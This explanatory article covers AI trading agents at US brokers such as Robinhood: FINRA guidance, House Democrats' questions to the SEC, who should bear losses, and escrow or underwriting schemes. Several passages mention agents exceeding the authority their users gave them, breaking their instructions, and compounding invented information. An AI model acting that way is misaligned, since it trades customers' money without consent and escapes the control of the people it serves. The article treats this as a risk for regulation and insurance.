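The testing rules are harder to apply to an agent because its orders can differ from one run to the next. A test would need many runs, and the firm would have to decide how many failures to accept.

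### What US regulators have said

US brokers must already apply pre-trade limits under the Market Access Rule, but those mainly protect brokers and markets. FINRA provides the most specific guidance on AI agents. Its 2026 report, published in December 2025, was the first in the annual series to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). One of those risks is that an agent may exceed the authority its user meant to give it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) concluded that FINRA expects firms to keep at least some human oversight of generative AI after setting it up.

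FINRA was still gathering information in January 2026, when it asked its member firms how they were approaching agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026). By December 2026, a quarter of the firms had told FINRA they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to Almazora. In its new report, FINRA warned that agents can compound errors that begin with invented information.

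These reports suggest good practice but don't create new legal duties. They mostly cover agents that firms use in their own work. Robinhood's in-app agent is harder to classify because the firm supplies it but the customer instructs it.

A group of House Democrats asked the SEC about this on June 23, 2026, in a letter that the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026) published. Their 13 questions to the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, include:

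- whether the SEC had approved these products, or required safeguards such as limits on funding and order size
- whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's legal duties
- when an AI agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser
- whether the SEC had assessed the risks of prompt injection and of many agents trading alike
- whether the SEC has enough authority to deal with these risks, or needs Congress to act.

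The question about brokers' duties may matter most to customers. Under Regulation Best Interest, a US broker that recommends a trade to a retail customer must act in that customer's best interest. According to Roberts, Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice. That is plausible for an outside agent. But if an agent in Robinhood's own app suggests a stock using tools that Robinhood built, a regulator could more easily treat the suggestion as the broker's recommendation.

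The lawmakers also urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' predictive software, which it had withdrawn in June 2025. They asked for written answers by July 31, but the SEC does not appear to have published any. Two months after the deadline, Roberts wrote that it was still unclear who would be liable if an agent's trading went wrong.

### Who should bear the loss

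Robinhood compares acting on an agent's suggestions to asking the internet or a friend. The comparison is partly fair because customers choose the model, write the instructions and decide whether to approve trades. If brokers had to repay losses on bad trades, customers could tell their agents to take enormous risks, then keep any profit and have the broker cover any loss.

But a friend can't place the order. Every order passes through the broker's systems, where a check on its size or on the day's total costs almost nothing to run. The broker can write that check once for all 150,000 customers, while a customer who wanted the same protection would need their own program between the agent and the broker. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. By that rule, the broker should generally bear the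 cost of an order that is obviously too large.

The broker also gains when agents trade more. The Information reports that trading activity brought in most of Robinhood's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Robinhood charges no commission on stocks, but trading firms pay it for customers' orders. These firms might pay less for agents' orders if those are harder to profit from. Still, Robinhood could benefit from an agent that trades 20 times a day even if the trading hurts the agent's owner.

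The two sides' arguments apply to different losses. If a customer asks for a stock and its price falls, the customer should bear the loss. If the broker offers a $500 limit but lets a $5,000 order through, the broker should pay. The hard case is when an agent buys $500 of the wrong stock. The order is within every limit the broker could reasonably have enforced, but the customer never asked for it, and the AI company's terms may exclude liability for it.

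Credit card law has the same gap. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50, but use is unauthorized only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent that orders the wrong shoes may well have that authority, because the customer gave it the card for shopping, so the cap may not apply.

### Paying for mistakes in advance

The Agentic Risk Standard, a 2026 proposal by researchers, would set the terms for these cases by contract before the agent starts work. If only the agent's fee is at stake, it stays in escrow until the work passes a check. If the agent has to handle the user's money, as in trading, an underwriter assesses the risk, charges for covering it and reimburses the user after a covered failure. The underwriter can also require the agent's operator to put up collateral.

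Such a contract needs a definition of failure that both sides can check, so it can't cover vague instructions. If an underwriter covered a request to invest in promising energy companies, it might end up insuring the customer against a fall in energy stocks.

Setting the price is also difficult. If 1% of $2,000 accounts each year have a covered loss of $1,000, the expected annual cost is $10 per account. If 10% do, the cost rises to $100, or 5% of the balance. Without published data on how often agents break their instructions, an underwriter would have to guess the rate, and a cautious one would guess high.

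Many claims could also arrive at once, because so many agents use the same few models. Fire insurers usually avoid this problem because their customers' houses rarely burn down on the same day. Suppose a faulty model update made one in ten of Robinhood's agents break its instructions and lose half the money in its account. With $250 million across all the accounts, and average balances in the affected ones, claims would total $12.5 million.

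An underwriter could reduce this risk by charging less for accounts with a daily spending limit or a repeat limit, as home insurers do for houses with alarms. Brokers that offered those limits could then advertise cheaper cover.
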